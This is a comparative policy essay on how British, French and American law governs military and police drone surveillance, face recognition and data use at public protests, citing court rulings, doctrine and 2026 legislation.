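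In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights rejected Margaret Murray's challenge to Army record-keeping. Soldiers had entered her Belfast home in 1982, taken down details of her family, and arrested her on suspicion of helping to raise money for IRA weapons. They photographed her at an Army centre without her knowledge and released her without charge after a few hours. The court accepted that the Army could record and keep basic personal details of an arrested person, and even of others present at the arrest, as part of investigating terrorism.

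The judgment gives the government some support, but it concerned soldiers acting under a statute who dealt with a suspect during a campaign that had killed thousands. At a march in an English city there would be no such statute or campaign, and the soldiers watching the screen would be recording people who were not suspected of anything.

### Watching the Channel

From 2020 the Home Office asked for military help to spot small boats carrying migrants across the English Channel. RAF aircraft patrolled, and the Army flew Watchkeeper drones, bought for use in war, from an airfield in Kent. The crews passed on what they saw, and civilian border officers met the boats. This was military surveillance for law enforcement, but the crews were looking for vessels on open water and did not need to identify anyone.

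The Royal Navy then took charge of the government's response in the Channel from April 2022 until January 2023, in Operation Isotrope. Under the doctrine, the armed forces are expected to play a supporting role in domestic matters. Ministers departed from this without legislation or a prior vote by MPs, though the Commons Defence Committee examined the operation.

The Channel flights also show how loosely ministers can apply the criteria. The Home Office hired drones from a private company to watch the same waters, so a commercial alternative existed for at least part of the work. Ministers could still argue that the company could not supply enough aircraft, and no outside body has to check that claim before ministers approve a request.

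### Analysts in the pandemic

During the pandemic, military analysts worked with data about the British population. According to the Ministry of Defence, an Information Manoeuvre Group, staffed largely by reservists, compared local infection figures and combined them with reports from those areas to predict which outbreaks would grow. The group also anticipated several requests for military help before civil authorities made them, and headquarters sent testing teams to some places based on its analysis.

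Few people would object to this, and the doctrine describes outbreaks and hospitals rather than named individuals. But MACA depends on a civil authority recognising a need and then asking for help. Military analysts who have the data and see the need first can shape that request. At a protest, for example, a military forecast of disorder might persuade the police to ask for a drone.

The Army's 77th Brigade, which specialises in information and influence, did more controversial work. It appears in the doctrine only as a source of liaison officers, but in April 2020 General Sir Nick Carter, then head of the armed forces, told a Downing Street press conference that the brigade was helping to quash rumours and counter disinformation about Covid-19.

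In January 2023 the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch published a whistleblower's account of working in the brigade. The whistleblower said that the team had reported on public opinion and collected social media posts by ordinary people worried about the government's policies. Analysts were not supposed to monitor British citizens, but according to the whistleblower they treated an account as possibly foreign unless it gave a real name and nationality.

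The ministry has maintained that the brigade does not direct its operations at the British public. The government said the units involved had used publicly available material to assess disinformation trends and had not targeted individuals or interfered with anyone's freedom to debate.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. An analyst who studies a trend has to collect individual posts, so a team can read thousands of people's opinions without targeting any of them. Software that follows everyone in a square also targets nobody until somebody asks about one person. If the whistleblower is right about how the analysts treated nationality, the rule against monitoring citizens was almost useless, because most people do not state their nationality online. The only public evidence for that part of the account is the whistleblower's testimony.

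### What the data laws allow

The Data Protection Act 2018 applies different rules depending on who uses personal data and why. Part 3 covers police forces and certain other bodies, including ministerial government departments, when they use data for law enforcement. Part 4 covers the intelligence services MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Most other uses, including those in the ordinary work of the armed forces, come under Part 2 and the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

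Under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, matching faces to identify people is "sensitive processing". Without the person's consent, the police must show that the matching is strictly necessary for law enforcement and meets one of a list of conditions, and they must have a written policy on it. Part 2 generally bans using biometric data to identify people, but lifts the ban for defence purposes if there are appropriate safeguards. It also lets the armed forces set aside most of the rights people have over their data, such as the right to see it, where defence requires this.

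The purpose of a drone flight can therefore matter more than who flies the drone. Soldiers who match faces for the police are doing law enforcement, and since the Ministry of Defence is a ministerial department, the strict rules in Part 3 should apply to it as well as to the police. The ministry would need separate legal authority to keep the video for training its own software, because data collected for law enforcement can be used for other purposes only if the law allows it.

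A flight that began as a military exercise would at first fall under the looser rules in Part 2. If the crew happened to record a march and the ministry gave the video to the police, the police would have to justify their own use of it under Part 3. But the defence exemptions would have covered the recording, and few of the people filmed would ever find out.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is stricter but covers less. It regulates the interception of communications, access to phone records, hacking, and the intelligence services' use of large personal datasets. The chief of defence intelligence is one of the few officials who can apply for an interception warrant, which both a minister and a judicial commissioner must approve. Filming a public square does not intercept communications, so the Act would not apply to the protest drone unless it also carried a stingray or similar device. The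 Act's rules on large datasets cover only MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, so they would not apply to a collection of face images held by the Army.

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 governs covert surveillance in public places, including surveillance by the armed forces. Surveillance is covert if those responsible take steps to keep people from knowing about it. If a drone flew too high to be seen and the police did not announce it, a senior officer would probably have to authorise any surveillance of particular people as necessary and proportionate. That officer can belong to the organisation carrying out the surveillance.

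### Bridges and the rules for police

In August 2020, in the most important British judgment on face recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully. The force had scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, in a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and while he was demonstrating outside a defence industry exhibition in 2018. The court found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras, so the interference with his privacy was not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The force had also assessed the privacy risks inadequately and had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

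The judges did not ban the technology or require a new Act of Parliament. A published police policy could count as law for this purpose if it limited officers' choices clearly enough. The judges also rejected Bridges's argument that scanning him had been disproportionate.

London's police then rewrote their policy, and the High Court upheld the new version in April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*. Thompson and Carlo, who runs Big Brother Watch, argued that the policy still let officers use facial recognition cameras almost anywhere in London. The police had stopped Thompson near London Bridge after the system matched him to a photograph of his brother.

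The court disagreed, calling the policy's limits "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of an individual officer. The policy allows live face recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations such as major events, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be present. It sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior approval. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of people it does not match. Before each use, officers must weigh the risk of discouraging lawful protest.

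The ruling leaves much undecided about protests. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or challenge the use of the cameras at major public events as such. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, considers that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that the decision was set to be appealed.

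In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, the Home Office describes the existing rules as a patchwork and promises a statute that would allow police to use the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The Home Office cites this year's Notting Hill Carnival as an example of the benefits. The technology led police there to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrest seven of them. The other 79 were on the watchlist, but police did not arrest them for breaching any order.

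It is unclear whether the proposed law will cover soldiers. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes to cover law enforcement "and other public bodies", which could include the armed forces. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) describes a narrower scheme, limited to law enforcement and some safeguarding work in England and Wales. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the law to depend on what a tool is used for and to apply to every public body that does law enforcement. That approach would cover a soldier who matched faces for the police.

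In mid-November the government had still not put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomes the plan but asks who will judge whether a particular use is acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. He also expects face recognition to spread to drones. Police practice is moving faster than the legislation, with 100 London officers already trying out handheld face scanners. Big Brother Watch (2026) criticises the scans as intrusive and done without consent.

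### The protest drone over a British city

If the police in London asked for the drone, they would struggle with the criterion on alternatives, because police forces have their own drones and the London force already uses live face recognition. They would have to argue that no police or commercial aircraft could watch a crowd of 50,000 for long enough. There is a reasonable precedent in the floods of early 2014, when police helicopters could supply only low-level pictures and the RAF sent Sentinel and Tornado aircraft to photograph a wider area. That argument justifies borrowing an aircraft to see the whole crowd, but not having soldiers match faces, which the police can do themselves.

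If ministers approved the flight anyway, the force would also need to fit it within its own policy. A peaceful march is not a crime hotspot, but the police might call the operation protective security or show specific intelligence that particular people on the list would attend. The policy that the High Court approved concerns overt use, so it would not cover an unannounced drone high above the square.

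The soldiers would then be using a system without adequate rules. The doctrine lists support for police investigations, including the search for missing people, among the uses of military surveillance, but it does not give the criteria that *Bridges* requires for deciding whom the software may look for and where. A court would therefore probably look to the police policy. If that policy did not cover a military system, the operation would have the same defect as the one in Cardiff, even if ministers had signed the request.

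The watchlist of 500 would have to meet the force's criteria, and the police themselves should compile it and set the alert threshold. Most of these problems would disappear if the drone only counted the crowd and the video was too coarse to identify anyone. Keeping the video and searching it later would each need a separate justification.

People in the crowd would find it easier to get into court than protesters in the United States do under *Laird v. Tatum*. Bridges won although the police had only scanned his face, and in 2026 the London police accepted that Carlo had standing to bring her claim even though, unlike Thompson, she had not been wrongly stopped. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets victims sue any public authority, including the Ministry of Defence, and the ICO can also investigate misuse of data. But someone would first have to know about the flight. No soldier or minister would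 face prosecution merely for departing from the doctrine.

### Whether ministers and Parliament are enough

The government's case for the British system is that a named minister answers for every deployment. A defence minister can refuse a bad request, which is quicker than going to court and does not require a judge to decide what counts as policing. Nobody in Britain has had to argue, as lawyers did over Los Angeles, about whether a roadblock counted as "protection". MPs can also question the minister. In December 2022, for example, during a wave of strikes, the government set out the criteria for military help in a written statement, which Parallel Parliament (2022) reproduces.

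The number of requests weakens the claim that ministers look closely at each one. Statewatch's *UK deployment of armed forces in support of civilian authorities*, drawing on a House of Commons briefing, reports between 123 and 157 requests a year from 2016 to 2019, then 550 in 2020. The 2020 total averages more than ten a week during an emergency, when ministers had little time, and the doctrine allows them to delegate decisions to military commanders in a crisis of that size. MPs also cannot learn from yearly totals what software the soldiers used. General Carter publicly mentioned the 77th Brigade's work in 2020, but the detailed allegations about it came from a whistleblower almost three years later.

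Critics can add that the criteria are only doctrine, which the ministry can rewrite without a vote. It has issued new editions regularly. A notice on the *JDP 02 (2nd Edition) Addendum* (2010), from the ministry's doctrine centre (DCDC), records that a third edition replaced the second in February 2017. The fourth followed less than five years later. The current edition already lets ministers waive the criteria.

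Part of this criticism has a good answer. British courts generally expect the government to follow its published policies unless it has a good reason not to, so the doctrine has some legal force while it lasts. The London police changed their face recognition policy without a vote in Parliament, and the High Court still accepted the policy as law. A statute does not guarantee clear limits either, as the Insurrection Act shows.

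But the police policy passed because it restricts whom officers may look for, where and why, while the military doctrine mostly settles who asks, who approves and who pays. Ministerial approval is therefore a reasonable safeguard against unnecessary deployments, but it does little to limit what the troops' software does after they arrive. The planned statute could address this by naming the armed forces among the public bodies it covers. It could also require the police to state in any request for military surveillance whether the system will identify people. A minister would then have to approve the face matching itself, and MPs could question that specific decision.

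## France: a military force that does police work

French rules on police drones already cover the armed forces as well as the police, and they forbid face recognition no matter who flies the drone. The planned British statute might do both. France could not rely on keeping soldiers out of police work, because the roughly 100,000 members of its gendarmerie are soldiers whose job is police work.

### What gendarmes are and what they do

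The gendarmerie descends from the monarchy's mounted military police and took its present name in 1791, during the Revolution. France's defence code (Code de la défense) defines it as an armed force established to ensure that the laws are executed. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use soldiers for almost exactly that purpose. Gendarmes have military ranks and discipline and mostly live in barracks, but they also patrol roads, check identities, make arrests and investigate crimes under the direction of prosecutors and judges.

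The national police, a civilian force, covers Paris and most larger towns. The gendarmerie covers the rest, about 95% of the territory and half the population. Squadrons of mobile gendarmes regularly reinforce the police in cities for riot control, so both forces would probably be present at a march of 50,000 people in a city centre. The prefect, who represents the government in each département, directs the operation.

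Control of the gendarmerie passed from the defence ministry to the interior ministry in stages. The interior minister began directing its police work in May 2002, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The budget was transferred on 1 January 2009, and the law of 3 August 2009 completed the process. The interior minister is now responsible for the force's organisation, management and equipment. The defence minister keeps authority over its military missions, such as operations abroad, and over discipline, as the bill in the Assemblée nationale's *1re séance du 2 juillet 2009* (2009) set out.

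Supporters of the transfer told deputies that it would not merge the gendarmerie with the police or change its military status, according to the Assemblée nationale's *3e séance du 1er juillet 2009* (2009). In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, Socialist deputies replied that an armed force could belong only under the defence minister, and that the gendarmerie's second employer should be the courts, not the interior ministry. Soldiers would police the countryside under either minister, so these deputies were defending a separation of powers within the government.

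A French version of the Posse Comitatus Act would have to exempt the gendarmerie, because otherwise half the country would have no police. But the law would then not cover the soldiers most likely to use surveillance software on civilians. Asking whether a gendarme directly participates in law enforcement would not help either, because gendarmes always do.

### The requisition, and who still needs one

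Under article L. 1321-1 of the Code de la défense, the rest of the armed forces may not act inside the country for civil defence or security without a lawful requisition. The principle goes back to laws of 1791, which made civilians responsible for public order and limited military commanders to commanding their own troops.

Until the 2009 reform, the prefect also needed a requisition to use gendarmes to keep order. The committee text published by the Assemblée nationale removed this requirement, but required special authorisation when keeping order called for "specific military means". Parliament kept that condition, which has mattered mainly for armoured vehicles. The law therefore removed a control on requests for gendarmes just as the interior minister gained full control of the force.

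The prefect usually issues the requisition for the army, navy and air force, though judicial authorities can too. The requisition must be in writing and state its purpose. The civil authority specifies the result it wants, and the military commander chooses how to achieve it. As in Britain, a prefect can therefore ask for security around a march without deciding which software the soldiers will use. Officials are supposed to turn to the armed forces only if civilian means do not exist or are insufficient, unsuitable or unavailable.

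A joint doctrine from the armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2016), also allows soldiers to act at home in response to an agreed request for support. Such requests suit transport, engineering or disaster relief, where nobody expects the troops to control people. Soldiers under requisition do not gain the powers of gendarmes, so they cannot check identities or investigate crimes. They can hold someone caught in the act of a serious offence, but only as any citizen can.

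The French government has used requisitions, a procedure meant for particular needs, to keep soldiers on the streets for more than a decade without declaring war or a state of siege. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in January 2015, it launched Operation Sentinelle, sending about 10,000 soldiers to guard synagogues, stations and other likely targets. The operation has continued since, with varying numbers of troops.

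In March 2019, the government also used Sentinelle soldiers to guard public buildings in Paris during the yellow vest protests so that the police could concentrate on the crowds. Ministers said the troops would not confront protesters, but the military governor of Paris alarmed many people by saying that soldiers could open fire if lives were at risk. Soldiers requisitioned only to guard a building can therefore end up close to a protest.

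Military drones have also supported major events. The air force flew Harfang drones, a type it also used in Afghanistan, for the Pope's visit to Lourdes in 2008 and the G8 summit at Deauville in 2011. At the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics, Reaper drones joined the fighter jets, radar aircraft and helicopters that guarded the sky over Paris. These flights were part of air security, a standing military mission under the prime minister that does not need a new requisition for each event. The mission is meant to stop threats from the air, but a surveillance drone's camera can also film people on the ground.

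### How the courts grounded police drones

The limits on gendarmes come from a different set of rules, which began with a dispute over the Paris police's use of drones. During the first Covid-19 lockdown, in spring 2020, the police flew drones over the city to find forbidden gatherings. The police said the drones stayed at 80 to 100 metres, filmed only wide views and carried no memory card, so nobody could be identified from the pictures.

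On 18 May 2020, a judge of the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ordered the flights to stop. The drones had a zoom and could fly lower, and nothing in the equipment prevented the police from identifying people. The flights therefore involved personal data, and the government needed to issue a legal text after consulting the data protection authority, the CNIL. The police could resume the flights once that text was in place or identification was technically impossible.

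The Paris police then flew drones over protests with software that blurred people before the images reached the command centre. On 22 December 2020 the Conseil d'État stopped those flights as well. The drones sent clear images to a server for blurring, so the police were still processing personal data. The court also found that the ministry had not shown that it needed drones to keep protests safe.

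Both decisions were based on what the equipment could do, not on what its operators meant to do with it. This makes it harder to defend a powerful military system by arguing that its operators will use it only to count. The rulings also applied whether the operator was a civilian or a soldier. In January 2021, the CNIL reprimanded the interior ministry, which by then ran both police forces, and ordered it to stop flying drones until a law allowed it. French law does not let the CNIL fine the state, so a public reprimand and an order were among its strongest tools.

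Parliament then tried to supply the missing law. In May 2021, the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews legislation, struck down most of the new drone provisions in its decision *Loi pour une sécurité globale préservant les libertés* (2021). Drones can follow many people over a wide area without their noticing, and the law did not limit how long or how widely the police could film, or require them to use drones only as a last resort. The surviving provisions covered rescue services.

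A second version passed in January 2022, and the Conseil constitutionnel's *Loi relative à la responsabilité pénale et à la sécurité intérieure* (2022) upheld most of it with conditions. The law's main article, L. 242-5 of the internal security code, lets prefects authorise the police and the gendarmerie to film for a fixed list of purposes, including the safety of gatherings likely to cause serious public disorder. The article also covers soldiers deployed under a requisition, according to the Conseil's official commentary.

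The prefect must give written reasons and set the area, the number of cameras and the duration. An authorisation for a gathering ends when the gathering does. The Conseil constitutionnel added that the prefect must first check that less intrusive means would not work or would put officers in serious danger. Unless the recordings are already part of legal proceedings, the service may keep them for no more than seven days, and during that time nobody may look at them except to report an offence to the judicial authorities.

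The law also forbids sound recording, face recognition on the drone and any automated link to other databases. The Conseil constitutionnel ruled that the services could not run the images through a face recognition system on the ground either. The rules also cover crewed aircraft. According to a court filing by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2023), the chapter's title refers to cameras on aircraft, not only on drones.

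A decree of 19 April 2023 implemented the law, and the police used it within days. Vie publique's *Usage de drones par les forces de l'ordre* (2023), a government information page, notes criticism of drone flights over the May Day protests. Challengers told the Conseil d'État that the decree left practical limits to internal doctrine and did not require adequate publication of each authorisation. The second objection matters most to protesters, who cannot challenge a flight in time if they learn about it the next day. In June 2026, deputies from the left-wing party LFI proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to ban drones at political, union and campaign gatherings, which the 2022 law allows drones to film.

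Courts sometimes intervene in time. In July 2023, an administrative court in Pau suspended drone surveillance of part of the Spanish border because the prefect had not shown that less intrusive methods would fail.

### Video analysis without faces

The drone law covers filming, but a separate law, the *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (2023), governs software that analyses the footage. Article 10 of that law is the legal basis for the crowd-monitoring experiment around the 2024 Olympics and covers video from both drones and fixed cameras. A decree lists the eight kinds of event that may trigger an alert. The experiment had mixed results.

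The article forbids biometric identification, any processing of biometric data, face recognition and automated links with other databases. The software may therefore report that a street is overcrowded, but it may not identify the people there. An alert cannot by itself justify a decision about an individual. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld the article with reservations, one of which requires the prefect to end an authorisation as soon as its conditions no longer hold.

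The experiment has lasted much longer than the Games:

| Date | Event | End date of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Olympics law creates it | 31 March 2025 |
| April 2025 | Conseil constitutionnel strikes down an extension | No change |
| March 2026 | Law on the 2030 Winter Olympics revives it | 2027 |
| August 2026 | Conseil constitutionnel upholds most of the RIPOST law, which extends it again | 31 December 2030 |

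The 2025 attempt failed for a procedural reason. The Conseil constitutionnel found the extension unrelated to the transport security bill that contained it, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) told it in a later case. It did not decide that the software had been used for too long, so Parliament only had to put the extension in a more suitable bill.

RIPOST, a law on public order and everyday security, did more than change the date. The text adopted in July 2026 and published by the Assemblée nationale still limits the software to preventing terrorism and serious threats to people's safety. The 2023 law covered only sporting, recreational and cultural events. The new text adds events of any kind whose size or circumstances expose them to those risks, as well as buildings and public places on a list that the interior minister will draw up.

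The sponsors of the amendment restoring the extension, published by the Assemblée nationale, argued that it strictly kept the original purposes. It does, but they now cover many more places. Under the adopted text, an authorisation lasts a month for an event and up to three months for a place at exceptional risk, and both are renewable. Where the risk is permanent, an authorisation can last as long as the permit for the cameras, normally five years. According to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026), the Conseil constitutionnel struck down several of the law's provisions but upheld most of it. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), written after the ruling, warns that the surveillance could become almost permanent and calls the method a "strategy of small steps".

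Other parts of the law give the police and the gendarmerie more data on vehicles. Both forces may keep number-plate records for a year. Officers can generally consult a record for a month, or for the full year in a criminal investigation with a magistrate's permission. The Assemblée nationale's text also lets both forces use plate readers temporarily to keep order at large gatherings. Under a three-year experiment, their intelligence units may use software to search the records for movements that suggest organised crime or car theft. The software may not use photographs of the people in the cars, and its alerts cannot by themselves justify a decision about anyone. The decree that sets its search criteria will stay secret.

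These rules name both the police and the gendarmerie, and they depend on the purpose and the data rather than on which force is involved.

### BriefCam: a banned function in a permitted product

A ban on face recognition works only if someone checks the software. BriefCam, an Israeli product, lets investigators search hours of recorded video for a particular type of vehicle or a person in a red coat, for example. Some versions can also search for a face. In November 2023, the investigative outlet Disclose reported that the national police had used BriefCam since 2015 without telling the CNIL.

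The CNIL inspected the interior ministry and several towns and published its findings in December 2024. The ministry's investigators had used BriefCam on recordings in criminal cases, which French law allows under certain conditions, but the ministry had not completed the required formalities in time. The CNIL also found that a unit had unlawfully used the face recognition function in an investigation. It gave the ministry formal notice to comply with the law and to prevent officers from misusing the function.

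The discovery supports both sides of the argument about French regulation. The regulator could enter the ministry, examine the software and establish what had happened, but it did so eight years after the police began using the product, and only after journalists had exposed it. If a military system offered to the gendarmerie had similar hidden functions, classified specifications could make the same inspection harder.

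### Gendarmes fly the drone

If gendarmes operate the drone in the protest example, they need no requisition and may do police work. The prefect has to authorise the flight, and can do so only if the march is likely to cause serious disorder and less intrusive means would not work. A peaceful march does not qualify just because it is large.

It is less clear whether software may then watch for dangerous crowding. The 2023 law did not allow this, because a political march is not a sporting, recreational or cultural event. The government can now argue that a march counts as one of the "events" in the 2026 text. The government would still have to show that the march's size or circumstances create a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm, and a fear of broken windows would not be enough. If it did, the software could flag dense areas, though the law does not expressly let it count everyone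 in the square.

Using software to follow a chosen person is much harder to justify. The decree does not include this in its list of events, so the experiment does not authorize it. French law restricts automated tracking more clearly than it restricts watching by an officer, who could still move the camera to keep a man in a red jacket in view if this served the purpose of the flight.

Matching faces against the watchlist of 500 people is unlawful, whether the drone or the computer on the ground does it, and the prefect cannot make an exception. Officers therefore have no alerts to check, and the arguments about thresholds and false alerts do not arise. The footage must be deleted within a week unless it becomes part of a case.

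People in the crowd can still be identified. During an investigation, French police and gendarmes may compare a suspect's face with photographs in the national criminal records database, a practice the Conseil d'État upheld in 2022. If someone breaks a shop window during the march, an investigator could run an image from an ordinary street camera through the database. As worded, the Conseil constitutionnel's 2022 condition should prevent the same search on drone footage, so protesters' protection depends partly on which camera filmed them.

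The prefect's order can be challenged before an administrative judge, who should rule within 48 hours in urgent cases involving fundamental freedoms. Associations can bring these cases themselves. In 2020, La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, did not have to prove that a drone had filmed them personally. Under *Laird v. Tatum*, an American group would probably have lost at the outset without such proof.

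### The army flies the drone

If the army operates the same drone, the prefect also needs a requisition. The police and the gendarmerie both have drones, so it would be hard to argue that civilian means were unavailable or insufficient, unless the army's drone could stay up much longer or see in conditions where theirs could not.

The 2022 drone law treats requisitioned soldiers much as it treats gendarmes. Even after a requisition, the prefect must authorise the cameras, the area and the duration, and the same ban on face recognition and the same seven-day limit apply. Soldiers could send pictures to the police command centre, and police officers or gendarmes would make any stops.

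If the army acted on an agreed request for support instead of a requisition, its crew would fall outside the wording of the drone article. They still could not film, because the Conseil d'État's 2020 rulings treated the lack of a legal text authorising drone filming as a reason to stop it. An air force Reaper on an air security mission is a harder case. It could record the march while looking for aircraft, and France's data protection law has separate, looser rules for defence. The police would need their own legal basis to use the recording, but a protester might never learn that it existed.

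### Does the gendarmerie keep soldiers out?

The best argument for the French model is historical. On 1 May 1891, soldiers sent to a workers' demonstration in Fourmies, a northern textile town, fired on the crowd and killed nine people. In 1907, part of a regiment mutinied when the army confronted protesting winegrowers in the south. In 1921, France created mobile gendarmerie units to specialise in public order, which spared conscripts from the work. Gendarmes learn to handle crowds and are accountable to prosecutors, and the state has rarely needed ordinary soldiers for crowd control since.

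Sentinelle weakens this argument but does not refute it. France had tens of thousands of trained gendarmes, but the government still put 10,000 other soldiers on the streets. It used them mainly as guards, though, and in 2019 it left crowd control to the police and gendarmes. In Los Angeles, the U.S. federal government had no such intermediate force, and it sent National Guard troops and Marines to operations that a judge found to be law enforcement.

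Critics can reply that the gendarmerie brings military habits and equipment into ordinary policing under another name. It is an armed force with armoured vehicles, and its members serve alongside other troops abroad. In March 2023, at a protest against a reservoir at Sainte-Soline in western France, gendarmes used more than 5,000 tear gas grenades in a few hours. Such a force needs no requisition to use software developed for the army, and since 2009 one ministry has controlled its budget, equipment and operations.

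There is much less evidence that surveillance software has followed this path. According to a student report from Mines Paris, the drones that police flew over protests before the 2020 bans were ordinary DJI Mavics, which weigh under a kilogram and lack the infrared cameras of military models. BriefCam was a commercial product, and the reports that exposed its use concerned the civilian national police. The gendarmerie's own crime prediction tool, PAVED, came from its criminal intelligence service. It uses past crime records to map areas where burglaries and vehicle crime are likely, and does not rank individuals.

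The *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), which updates France's military spending plans, could make it easier to transfer military technology to policing. It creates a national catalogue of drones that meet security and reliability standards, and allows a government body to buy them centrally. Companies that develop software at the state's expense under defence contracts must pay royalties when they sell it to customers other than the state, but sales to the gendarmerie and the national police would both be exempt. Because these measures could help policing in general, they give little support to the claim that military technology reaches policing through the gendarmerie's military status.

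The surveillance rules would apply to a transferred system in any case, but they are easier to change than the status of a force that dates from the Revolution. In three years, Parliament has extended an experiment meant for one summer's Games until 2030 and to far more places. The requirement to authorise "specific military means" could provide a second check if the government applied it to software built for the army as well as to armoured vehicles. Someone above the local commander would then have to approve a battlefield analysis system before gendarmes used it on a crowd, even if the next extension of the experiment allowed the software to do more.

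## United States: military databases, purchased records and AI contract terms

No US statute forbids the armed forces to link drone footage automatically to other databases, as French law does for any force that films a crowd. What the US armed forces may record about Americans depends mostly on a presidential order and the Department of Defense's own rules. The department also buys the kind of phone location records that police would generally need a warrant to demand. In 2026 two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, tried to limit domestic surveillance through the terms of their contracts with the department.

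### The Army's files on protesters

In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, revealed in a magazine article that the Army was keeping files on civilians who took part in politics. The programme had grown out of preparation for riots, because commanders whom the president might send into a city wanted to know what they would find there. Agents went to public meetings and wrote reports, which the Army sent by teletype to its posts around the country. It also stored information on a computer at Fort Holabird in Maryland.

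In 1972, the Supreme Court rejected the protesters' lawsuit, *Laird v. Tatum*, by five votes to four. It noted that most of the Army's information came from newspapers and other publications, and held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they could not show that the Army had used the information against them. The Court therefore never decided whether the files were lawful. Justice William Rehnquist, who had testified to Congress about the programme as a Justice Department official, refused to step aside and voted with the majority.

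The limits came instead from the department and Congress. The department's Directive 5200.27, which dates from the scandal, restricts what the armed forces may collect about civilians unconnected with them. The armed forces may, for example, gather information they need to protect bases or deal with civil disturbances, but must normally destroy it within 90 days. They may not collect information on someone solely because that person lawfully opposes government policy, or keep computer databases on such civilians unless the defense secretary or a delegate approves.

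The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person concerned allows it or the record falls within an authorised law enforcement activity. The last exception could cover footage from a drone flown over a protest at the request of police.

Despite these rules, the department again kept files on protests, though on a smaller scale. From 2003 it collected reports of possible threats to its bases in a database called TALON. In 2005 NBC News revealed that some entries described peaceful anti-war protests. The public had also learned of the earlier files from the press. The department closed the database in 2007.

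### What military intelligence may collect

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs the intelligence agencies, including the military ones. It lets them collect information about "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. For the military agencies, those procedures are in Department of Defense Manual 5240.01, issued in 2016.

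Under the manual, a unit may deliberately collect information about a US person only if it reasonably believes it needs the information for one of its authorised missions and the information belongs to a listed category. The categories include foreign intelligence, counterintelligence, threats to safety and publicly available information. The manual defines publicly available information to include anything a casual observer could see or hear and anything the public can buy.

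A march through a city centre automatically meets the second condition. The first is the obstacle, because a unit that does foreign intelligence has no mission that requires it to record a domestic protest. The order also forbids intelligence agencies from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of US persons.

The protection this gives a protester depends on what the government treats as foreign. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* notes that the Trump administration has designated foreign groups as terrorist organisations, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe. Intelligence agencies could then investigate Americans with even a remote connection to such a group. If the organisers of the march had once spoken at an event with one of these groups, a military unit could claim that watching them was part of its mission.

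The manual does not apply to non-intelligence units, which follow the older directive. The rules for a drone crew therefore depend on how the department classifies the crew and its aircraft. Confusion about this classification was part of the controversy over the National Guard's reconnaissance flights in 2020.

### When the military may tell the police

Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies keep and share incidentally obtained information that may show a breach of federal, state or local law. Under the manual, an intelligence unit may give a state or local agency information about a US person if it reasonably believes the agency needs the information for its lawful work. Sharing a large body of unreviewed data requires approval from the head of the military agency or a delegate.

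The order also allows the agencies to lend specialised equipment and expert staff to other federal bodies and, when lives are in danger, to local police. A general counsel must approve each loan of experts. The Posse Comitatus Act still applies, so a loaned analyst may not participate directly in law enforcement.

The rules restrict why an agency may collect information more tightly than what it may do with the information afterwards. If a military agency lawfully tracks phones to investigate a foreign plot, and the same records show who was in the square when someone set fire to a police car, it may tell the police even though it was not looking for the arsonist. When Executive Order 12333 was issued in 1981, such incidental discoveries usually depended on an analyst noticing something. Software that compares every record with every other can now produce them continually, and the order does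 not limit how many an agency may pass on.

### Location records: demanded or bought

Since 2018 police have generally needed a warrant to make a phone company reveal where a customer's phone has been. In *Carpenter v. United States*, prosecutors had obtained 127 days of records that placed a suspect's phone near four robberies. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, the rule that people lose their privacy in information they give to a business. The Supreme Court declined to apply it to phone location records because nearly everyone has to carry a phone and the records allow "near perfect surveillance" of its owner. Obtaining them was therefore a search under the Fourth Amendment.

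The Supreme Court extended this in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. After an armed robber held up a Virginia credit union, police used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building in the hour around the crime. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres roughly every two minutes. Six justices agreed that obtaining this data was also a search. The majority rejected the government's arguments that two hours of data was too little to count and that Okello Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching on a Google service. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was adequate.

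Police who forced a company to identify the phones at the protest would therefore be searching everyone in the square, and would normally need a warrant. Google can no longer answer such a demand, because in July 2025 it began storing these location records on users' phones.

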